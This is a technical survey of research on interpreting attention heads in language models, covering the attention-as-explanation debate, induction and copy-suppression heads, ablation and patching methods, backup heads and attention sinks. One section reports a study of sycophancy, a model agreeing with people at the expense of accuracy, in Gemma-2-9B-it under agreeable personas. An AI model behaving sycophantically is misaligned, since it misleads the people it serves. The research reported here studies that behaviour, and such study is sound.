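In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. Most of the experiments used recurrent networks, which update a hidden state after reading each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the hidden states, and a classifier made its prediction from that average.

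In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. On movie reviews, the rank correlation with gradients was about 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, which suggests that the correlation was low largely because the recurrent network's hidden states mixed information from different words.

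They then shuffled the weights at random, which often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. But when a model had detected diabetes in a patient's records, changing the weights did affect the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

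Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero and rescaled the others. In the vast majority of cases, the classifier's decision didn't change, even in models whose attention layer typically covered ten sentences or fewer. They also removed items one at a time until the decision changed. In 10 of their 16 models with context-mixing encoders, removing items in order of gradient took fewer removals than removing them in order of attention weight for more than half of the test texts. The weights did contain some information, though. When removing the item with the largest weight had less effect than removing a random one, the two items' weights tended to be nearly equal.

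In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. On some datasets, a model with uniform attention did about as well as one with learned attention (an F1 score of 0.960 against 0.964 on news articles), so altering the weights there unsurprisingly had little effect. They also pointed out that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking that any trained model would produce them.

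So they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, although the weights could not move as far as in the text-by-text search. To compare how informative the two sets of weights were, they used each to guide a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On movie reviews, the F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights, so the original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. On a dataset about anaemia, however, the imitators' weights did just as well as the originals. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried and failed to train such imitators for question answering and for inference between sentences.

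*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) helps explain why shuffling had so little effect. If the hidden states are all similar, their weighted average is about the same whatever the weights are. In recurrent networks trained to keep their hidden states more diverse, shuffling the weights changed the output significantly.

### What survives for single heads

The numbers from 2019 don't apply to attention heads in language models, because they depend on how similar the hidden states of particular recurrent networks were and on a design with one attention layer just before the prediction. GPT-2 small has many heads, and information can bypass any one of them through the residual stream. A single weight therefore affects the prediction less directly than it did in those classifiers, and I expect it to explain the prediction less well.

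Attention weights support claims about where a head attends much better than claims about influence. The weight is the actual coefficient in the head's output, and none of the 2019 experiments contradicts that. Alternative weights are also much less of a problem for claims about a head's role, because those claims cover many texts. A change to the weights that preserves the output on one text will generally alter it on another, where the value vectors are different. L5H1's attention to the induction target across 128 random sequences is good evidence about what its QK circuit computes, whether or not later components use the result.

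Kadem and Zheng (2026) similarly conclude in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that patterns are useful for generating hypotheses, but only interventions can establish which heads drive a model's behaviour. Yamagiwa and colleagues, who used patterns to label GPT-2 small's heads, also caution against treating patterns as explanations, and note that such explanations can be deliberately manipulated.

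How much evidence a description of a head's role needs depends on what it claims. The attention pattern is enough to show that L4H11 attends to the previous token. But the claim that L4H11 passes the previous token's identity to later layers is about the vectors the head writes and the components that read them, so an attention weight of 0.988 is not enough to support it.

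## Does a role seen on a few prompts hold across ordinary text?

Researchers often infer an attention head's role from a few prompts or from artificial text. On other text, the same head may have a narrower role, a broader one or several unrelated ones.

L5H1 and L5H5, the two strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small, score almost the same on repeated random tokens. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, varied how many consecutive tokens matched an earlier passage. With one matching token, L5H5 scored about 0.7 and L5H1 scored below 0.3. L5H1 rose above 0.7 only with longer matches. They then took real examples in which at least two tokens matched and changed the text so that only one did. L5H1's average attention to the induction target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. The random-token test doesn't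 show this difference because it repeats blocks of 100 tokens, so nearly every match is long.

Wider testing gave a simpler account of L10H7's role. In sentences about John and Mary, this head makes the correct name less likely, which looks like a fault. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it on web text similar to GPT-2's training data. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, L10H7 attends to that word and lowers its probability. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and L10H7 reduces the probability of "love", leaving more for "war". When they deleted everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained. The same role probably explains its fairly high induction score, since on repeated random tokens earlier heads predict the induction target,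 and L10H7 then attends to it.

### Examining a head on ordinary text

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues published HeadVis, a tool for studying any head in this way. They tried it on Claude Haiku 3.5 with a broad range of text. They usually choose a head with an extreme score on some metric and read its attention patterns on many passages.

Tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar vectors in the head, so behaviours that look separate may be one. As a check, HeadVis takes the token pairs for which the head writes the longest vectors and collects their queries, keys and outputs. It then projects each set onto the few directions in which the vectors vary most (principal component analysis). Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours, but the check is not conclusive, because the directions with the most variation may have no effect on the attention score, and behaviours can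 differ in directions that the projection leaves out.

The last step breaks the score for a single pair of tokens into parts, with a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It relies on features, which are directions in the residual stream that tend to be active on one recognisable kind of content, such as names of aunts and uncles. Researchers find them by training a separate network to rebuild the model's vectors from a small number of active features at a time. The set for Haiku 3.5 has 10 million. If u_a is the direction of feature a and f_a(i) is its strength at position i, then

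x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) u_a + bias + error

Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (W_Q u_a · W_K u_b) / √d_k + terms with the bias or error

This leaves out any rotation for position. Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the attended position, so researchers can rank the pairs by the size of their terms.

For example, Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a "Mary" feature at the query position interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". Independently, features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. A heat map would show both interactions as a single bright cell.

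In a version of the prompt with Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys at "Sally" in selected heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally", so the attributions had identified something the model was using.

However, they explain attention scores, not attention weights, which also depend on the other scores in the row. To explain why a head attended to one token, researchers also have to look at the other tokens' scores, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find which of those mattered.

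### Rhymes as repeats

One of the heads that Luger and colleagues examined does ordinary induction, but in a poem it also attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared before. The largest interaction was between a feature at the query position for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature at the attended position for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the attended token, as it does in exact induction, so the head made a line break more likely.

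Other heads match words across languages, opposites, related words such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Heads that copy after exact matches are often in early layers, while heads that match more loosely are more common in the middle layers. The standard induction score counts only exact repeats, so using it to select induction heads will tend to miss those in the middle layers.

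### Line widths, years and split words

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku 3.5 predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. One early head attended from each line break to the previous one and computed the width of the line with help from character-counting heads in the layer below.

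On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that this head also attends between the two parts of a split year, from "776" to "1" in 1776, and between the parts of a long word, from "ability" to "interpret". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and together covered most of the examples. The original description was correct but covered only one of the three behaviours.

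When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999, and both the attention patterns and the feature attributions had suggested that the head handles all of them alike. People who browse the examples on which a head attends most strongly are unlikely to notice cases where it fails to attend, so it is useful to test a controlled series of inputs as well.

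### Answers to multiple-choice questions, and much else

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku 3.5 in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. Some heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct option, where a "correct answer" feature was active. Suppressing that feature on the correct option and adding it to another shifted the model's answer. They warned that they had named the heads for their roles on that prompt and did not expect those to be the heads' only roles.

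Luger and colleagues followed up on one of these "answer selection" heads. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of its role, which the researchers say is typical of heads in the middle layers. Its queries, keys and outputs formed a continuous cloud without clusters.

Feature attributions were more informative. In code for classifying sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers, the head attended from a place where the model was about to produce some content to a place where features marked that content as relevant, then copied what was stored there. But the features differed between the examples, so the head might have had one role or many similar ones.

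The researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by W_K and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones also marked content as relevant, but in other contexts. These features are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the grouping comes from the head's own weights. When the researchers ran the same test on the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, they found only other features for years.

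Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, though they aren't fully convinced. One reason for doubt is that the description of the role is loose. "Copies whatever the model has marked as relevant" would fit many examples, and it is hard to say what would count against it. With a more precise description, they could check every passage for exceptions.

### Foreign cities and the word "a"

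The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. This suggested that the head avoids attending between things that belong together.

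Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences stating that five cities are in the same country, when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that did not distinguish the foreign city from the others would do this about 20% of the time.

They also compared the country's query with the cities' keys, after subtracting the average from each. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, averaged −0.47 for a country and its own cities and +0.01 for a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so W_Q and W_K reverse the sign. The foreign city gets the most attention only because the other cities match the query even worse.

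(The researchers call this "same-set suppression". What the head suppresses is attention, whereas L10H7 suppresses the probability of a word.)

The role was much less clear on ordinary text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region. In the strangest example, a passage about Zambia, "Ivory" from "Ivory Coast" attended strongly to an unrelated "a".

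Feature attribution showed that the largest interaction was between an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The Zambian feature came from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier word connected with the country. A head in an earlier layer attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features at "a", and the later head responded to those features rather than to the word itself.

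If this explanation is right, the weight should depend on which country the text mentions. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia cut the weight from 0.87 to 0.08, and using Lusaka, Zambia's capital, cut it to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Foreign countries therefore attend to the "a" more than Zambia does, but 0.27 is far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries probably explains only part of the original weight. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated one part of what this head does with places.

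### Several roles in one head

Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small to estimate how many have several roles. They trained a network to find features in the output of each attention layer, then inspected the ten features that depended most on each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles.

They confirmed one case without using features. L10H2 copies digits from earlier in a text, as in a series of captions that begins "Image 2/8", and also helps complete web addresses. On both tasks, ablating L10H2 did more damage on average than ablating any other head in its layer. The 90% figure is less certain because it depends on people's judgement of whether ten features are related. In the answer-selection head, for example, features that look unrelated may belong to one role.

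A head can have several roles without help from other heads, as Luger and colleagues point out. Its attention score is a sum over many pairs of features, so "776" and "1" can determine where it attends in one text and two line breaks can do so in another. It can also write in many independent directions, up to 64 in GPT-2 small, so later components can distinguish its output for a year from its output for a line break. A neuron in an MLP layer, by contrast, always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them.

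### One role in several heads

The heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, so several heads can share a role. Sharing can also be useful because each head can write only a limited range of vectors. Gurnee and colleagues found that no single head in Haiku 3.5 could produce enough variation to represent the number of characters in a line, and that many heads each contribute part of the representation.

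Luger and colleagues don't count this as an example of what they call attention superposition, because each of those heads makes sense on its own. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. They suspected such behaviours exist, but in May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, had already suggested, indirectly, that roles are often spread across heads. They trained networks to imitate attention layers of an 18-layer model, using 100,000 features that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features made less sense. This evidence doesn't identify a particular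 role and the heads that share it.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices in each layer of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that can extend across all of the layer's heads. In layer 1, one piece of W_Q and one piece of W_K are active on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%), and in several heads they raise the attention score mainly for recent tokens. Removing the W_Q piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other piece of W_Q had no distinguishable effect.

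L1H1, the model's clearest previous-token head, gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The same piece of W_Q also interacts with a piece of W_K that is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to those tokens in L1H1 and most other heads in the layer. L1H1 therefore has at least two roles, and it shares both with other heads.

This is good evidence that one role can be spread over several heads in a real, though small, language model. It doesn't quite fit what Luger and colleagues were looking for, since L1H1 is easy to recognise as a previous-token head without looking at the others. Bushnaq and colleagues also avoid calling this "superposition", because they reserve the term for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, which might not be true in general.

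Heads that share the previous-token role may not be interchangeable. Weak evidence suggests that they read mostly different parts of the previous token's vector. If so, a head with a modest previous-token score could still carry information that the top-scoring head does not.

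## How is a proposed role tested?

Researchers test whether a model uses a head's output by changing that output during a run and seeing how the model's predictions change. There are four common ways to do this, and each supports a different claim.

| Method | What replaces the head's output | What a changed prediction supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The model needs something in the output |
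| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a reference set of texts | The model needs the part of the output that varies across those texts |
| Activation patching | The head's output on one other prompt | The output carries information that differs between the two prompts, and the model uses it |
| Path patching | The head's output on another prompt, along chosen paths only | The head passes that information to a particular recipient |

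Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They run the model on an original prompt and an altered one, and store every head's output. They then rerun the original prompt, replacing one head's output with its output from the altered prompt and freezing all other heads at their original outputs. They record the input this produces at the recipient (for example, the queries of a later head). Finally, they run the original prompt again and change only the recipient's input, setting it to the recorded value. The replaced output can affect the recipient through MLP layers, but not through other heads.

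Even zero ablation is easy to get wrong. GPT-2's code multiplies the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer by W_O in one step, which mixes them into a single vector of 768 numbers. Zeroing 64 of those numbers removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared the faulty ablation with a correct one on GPT-2 small. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

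### When a head writes nearly the same vector everywhere

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average μ and the deviation δ(x) on a particular text x:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both μ and δ(x), while mean ablation removes only δ(x). The difference can be large for a head that mostly attends to the first token. If that token is a BOS token, its value vector is the same in every text. Suppose a head gives the BOS token a weight of 0.95 at nearly every position. The head's output is then 0.95 · W_O v_0 plus a small remainder, so μ is almost the whole output unless v_0 is very short.

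Later layers have always received this constant during training, and they may rely on it as a fixed offset. Zero ablation could therefore do a lot of damage even if the head moves hardly any information between tokens. Mean ablation keeps the constant, so any damage must come from the remainder. (A later section covers what ablations of such heads have found.)

Zero can also be far from neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement value v on a scale. If a component's activation is a on the current prompt and a′ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, the position on the scale is

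λ = (a + a′ − 2v) / (a′ − a)

λ is 1 for the normal value, −1 for the value from the opposite prompt and 0 halfway between them. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = (8 − 0) / (−2) = −4. The neuron then indicates "false" four times as strongly as it would on the false statement, so setting it to zero hasn't removed its signal.

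The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more for GPT-2 small, the source of many well-known head roles, than for some newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most sensitive to grammar in several models. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the effects of zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for mathematics. Performance on school-level word problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

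Mean ablation also has a weakness, since it keeps whatever the reference texts have in common. If they all repeat a name, the average output may still indicate the repetition. Wang and colleagues studied sentences with a repeated name, so they took their averages from sentences with three different names. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried often showed little difference between groups of heads.

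### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave "Mary" a higher logit (a score that it turns into a probability) than "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The researchers mainly measured the difference between the two logits, which averaged 3.56.

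"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output. It first used path patching to find heads that directly affect the logits. This method replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three random names. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 reduced the model's preference for "Mary", so these heads normally support the right answer. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 increased that preference.

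All five heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary", so a heat map would not show that they do different jobs. To see what each head would write, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors at name positions through its OV circuit and on to the logits. For the three supporting heads, the attended name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two opposing heads, it was among the five most suppressed tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They called the supporting heads name mover heads and the opposing heads negative name mover heads.

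They next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". By path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8. These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". When the researchers patched them, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

The four heads depend on earlier ones, including the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9, whose attention to the word after the first "John" had no obvious use here. The researchers patched these induction heads and the duplicate-token heads together. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching the four later heads, while patching in outputs that indicated a different position had at least 88%. In this task, the early heads therefore pass on the position of the first "John". "Induction head" accurately describes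 where L5H5 attends, but would have led to a wrong guess about what it contributes here.

The full circuit has 26 heads, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference when everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated. The circuit finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, so an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should make the model fail. Adding one raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas an extra "John" lowered it to 0.4%. But the account is incomplete. The researchers searched for the most revealing heads to remove and found sets whose removal left the circuit and the full model with logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

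### Why some heads lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads reduce the model's confidence in case its prediction is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later explained their behavior as copy suppression, the role described earlier for L10H7. In the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses that prediction.

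They tested the two halves of this description separately. For the OV circuit, they computed what L10H7 would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens suppressed most. For the QK circuit, they gave the head a query that represented a prediction of one token. In 95.7% of cases, the best-matching key belonged to that token.

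GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the second result could just mean that L10H7 matches identical words. As a check, replacing the prediction in the query with the model's representation of the word itself made the match much weaker. Removing everything from the head's output except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect, as reported earlier. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part concerns what L10H7 writes.

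### Backup heads

The main objection to ablation is that other heads can compensate for the ablated ones, which makes the ablated heads seem unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together in the indirect-object circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to supply the name. The researchers labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. L10H7, which normally opposes the right name, now slightly supported it.

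This also happens on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of heads in Pythia-1B with outputs from other texts. Over a million tokens, later components compensated for many heads in the later layers. The compensation was imperfect, so replacing a head's output usually still had a small but noticeable effect.

One answer is to freeze the other heads so that they can't react, as path patching does. This is how Wang and colleagues could identify the name movers despite the backups. Another is to ablate the backups as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

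That requires knowing which heads are backups. To find them, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice and compare:

growth = effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers − effect with the name movers in place

A backup head should have a small effect while the name movers are intact and a larger one after they are removed. Ranking heads by this growth placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Among the attribution methods tested that examine only the intact model, the best scored 67%. Removing other sets of three heads instead, matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage caused, lowered the figure from 94% to 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers in particular. The method requires the researcher to specify the primary heads.

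"Backup" suggests a component that waits until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of these components are active all along. They varied the strength of a signal and found that a later component's contribution changes roughly in a straight line:

contribution = own part + γλ

If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal even in the normal model. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair. Of the ten testable heads in the indirect-object circuit, seven followed this rule, all with negative γ.

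Copy suppression is a clear example, because L10H7 has nothing to suppress once the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to the two negative heads. The backup name movers instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. In both cases, the result of an ablation reflects both the loss of the head and the reactions of later heads.

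### A large shift in attention with almost no effect

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, July 2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations that pressured it to agree. In each one, the model played a neutral persona and three agreeable ones, motivated by warmth, social reward or fear of conflict. The researchers measured how the attention of 96 heads in six layers differed between the agreeable personas and the neutral one, and then ablated the heads.

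Layer 26, head 12 (L26H12) had the largest shift in attention under all three agreeable personas, but ablating it barely changed the model's output. L30H7 was not unusual on any of the six measures, which covered the head's attention and the size of its output. Yet ablating it disrupted the model's predictions 2.34 times as much under the warm persona as it did on average under the other two.

Jain and colleagues conclude that L26H12's shift is a consequence of the persona and not a cause of the behaviour. This is plausible because anything that changes the residual stream can change where later heads attend. But the effect could also be small because other heads compensate, so the result is better evidence that the model can produce the behaviour without L26H12 than that it doesn't use the head's output.

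### Comparing chosen heads with random ones

Vision-language models turn an image into tokens that heads can attend to. Researchers have looked for "visual heads" by ranking heads on how much they attend to the relevant part of an image, then testing the top ones. Two such studies in 2026 each compared their top heads with a single random set of heads. Kadir and Sonntag (October 2026) showed in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* that comparing with only one random set can be misleading.

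They selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in 12 ways, by combining:

- two kinds of question (about a numbered panel, or of the form "Find the truck")
- three places to measure attention from (the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the generated answer)
- two collections of images (comics and photographs)

Each combination gave a set of 100 heads, about 9% of the model's total. Each set was compared with 20 random sets (250 for two of the sets) that had the same number of heads in every layer, so that a chosen set could not stand out just because of which layers its heads were in.

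The first test stopped a set of heads from attending to the image while the model answered 400 multiple-choice questions about what a photograph showed. The score was how much the right answer's probability fell, minus how much it fell when the photograph didn't match the question. The table gives the results for heads selected with "Find the truck" questions.

| Attention measured from | Images used for selection | Chosen heads | Average of random sets |
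|---|---|---|---|
| Question tokens | Comics | 0.116 | 0.002 |
| Question tokens | Photographs | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| Last token | Comics | 0.002 | about 0 |
| Last token | Photographs | −0.002 | about 0 |

The two sets selected from question tokens scored higher than all 250 of their random sets, by 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations. Sets designed to cause general damage scored 0.025 at most, so the effect was not just the result of disrupting many heads. The 100 heads that attended most to images overall scored −0.002. Attending to the image was therefore not enough to make a head necessary for answering questions about it.

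The second test steered the heads' attention towards one picture in a grid of four. The score was the probability of the right answer when the heads attended to the right picture, minus that probability when they attended to a wrong one. None of the 12 sets did significantly better than its random sets. One of the sets that had done well in the first test scored 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for its random sets.

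Random sets of heads with matched layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing the visual heads with only one random set could have made them look excellent or useless. Kadir and Sonntag steered as strongly as earlier work did, and a small trial suggests that some chosen sets do stand out when the steering is weaker.

### Enough evidence to name a role

Even if heads have a larger effect than random heads, that doesn't identify their role. Huang tested GPT-2 small on an ideal task for an induction head. Each prompt contained four words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the right continuation was the fourth word. Huang chose the five heads whose ablation did the most damage on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Huang measured the log-probability of the right word because the model was right 99.5% of the time and could become much less confident without making more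 mistakes.

Ablating one of the five heads reduced the log-probability by 0.412 on average, against 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of heads had as large an effect. But the five heads also mattered for arithmetic, and a larger rerun gave no clear evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.274). Huang therefore doesn't claim that the five heads perform induction.

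Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and none is among GPT-2 small's well-known induction heads. The induction heads L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9 can probably compensate for one another, while many tasks depend on the earliest layers. A ranking by ablation alone would have left out the heads whose attention patterns fit the task best.

A proposed role needs evidence for each part of its description. To call a head a name mover, researchers should show that it attends to names in texts that rule out simpler patterns, and that its OV circuit promotes the names it attends to. Patching the head should also affect the predicted name on new prompts more than patching many random heads from the same layer does. If ablating the head has little effect, they should repeat the ablation with likely backup heads removed. A claim that the head passes information to another head also needs path patching,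 and a claim about its main role needs tests on ordinary text.

L10H7 meets most of these conditions, so "copy suppression head" is a well-supported name. For the visual heads selected from question tokens, the evidence shows that the model needs them to attend to the image, but not what information they take from it. For L26H12, the evidence supports only a description of how the head's attention changes.

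## What purpose does attention to the first token serve?

Attention to the first token most likely gives a head somewhere to put its weight when it has no useful information to move, since the weights in each row of the attention pattern must sum to one. A second explanation is that it stops information from different tokens blending together over the model's many layers. The two explanations are mostly compatible, though the evidence for the first is stronger.

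### From separator tokens to attention sinks

Vig and Belinkov (2019) noticed attention to the first token in GPT-2 and called it "null attention". Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found something similar in BERT in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). On 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them close to the 128-token maximum, more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token. An even split would have given the two separators in a typical passage about 1/64 of the attention.

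More than 90% of the separators' attention went to themselves and each other. This suggests that they weren't collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to read, since heads should then attend from the separators to the whole passage.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a no-op, which a head uses when its function doesn't apply. For example, one head attends from direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. Words that aren't nouns are rarely direct objects, and from those words the head mostly attends to the separator. Clark and colleagues also computed how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, the effect of a small change in that attention was very small. This fits a no-op, although it doesn't show what a large change would do.

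Xiao and colleagues came across attention sinks in 2023 while trying to save memory. A model that generates a long text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and they tried keeping only the most recent ones. When Llama-2-13B kept only the last 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 instead lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so it hardly mattered which tokens they were.

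Their explanation was that discarding the first tokens removes much of the softmax's denominator. In the earlier example row for "Mary waved back", the BOS token contributes 54.6 of the 65.7, so removing it would multiply every other weight by about six. The head would then write far more from tokens it had given little weight. They argued that the sink exists because the model has to put unneeded weight somewhere. Su and colleagues trace this idea to *Quantizable Transformers*, by Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, also from 2023.

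### A task that requires a sink

A head could also write nothing by attending to several tokens whose value vectors cancel out, or to the current token if that token's value vector is zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a task for which these alternatives fail.

Each sequence starts with a BOS token and has one trigger token at a random position, with ordinary tokens in the other positions. The vectors of the trigger and ordinary tokens contain random numbers. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the trigger's vector and all earlier vectors except the BOS token's. At every other position, it must output zeros.

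The theorem covers any model with a single softmax attention layer. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level such that if the model's worst-case error is below it, then

a_i0 ≥ 1 − ε at every position i except the trigger

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sequences. As the error goes to zero, the first-token weight therefore has to approach one wherever the correct output is zero.

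The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the error keeps shrinking while the head still gives an ordinary token a weight of, say, 0.1 at some non-trigger position. The output there must be almost zero. Other tokens can't be cancelling this token's contribution, because the output must also be almost zero in shorter sequences that leave nothing to cancel it. So the vector that the head writes for this token must be almost zero.

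But the head uses the same W_V and W_O at the trigger, where its output has to reflect what the token contains. If two different tokens both produce vectors close to zero, the output at the trigger will be nearly the same for both, although the correct averages differ. The trigger's own contribution can't make up the difference, because it points in the same direction in both cases. The BOS token is never part of the average, so the head can write a zero vector for it without losing information needed for the average, and attention weight on BOS then adds nothing to the output.

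Ran-Milo also proves that ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the BOS token at these positions. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and divides positive ones by the number of tokens so far instead of by their sum, so the attention weights at a position can all be zero. In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, one-layer softmax models put nearly all their weight on the BOS token at every non-trigger position. ReLU models were about as accurate and put almost no weight there.

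The result for deeper models is much weaker, guaranteeing only a weight near one on the BOS token at one or more positions in at least one layer. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head gave the BOS token almost no weight. The proofs also leave out MLP layers and the residual stream, and they concern one artificial task. They show that a softmax head can need a sink, but not that a particular head in a language model does.

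Súkeník and colleagues object to another assumption, that any pair of token vectors found somewhere in a sequence can also occur at the second and third positions. This assumption is unrealistic if the vectors depend on position. They prove a similar result without it for heads that copy earlier tokens in some cases and output zero in others. Their proof assumes that the BOS token's value vector is zero. It also requires the other vectors to meet some geometric conditions, which they found to hold in pretrained models.

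### Training without the sum-to-one constraint

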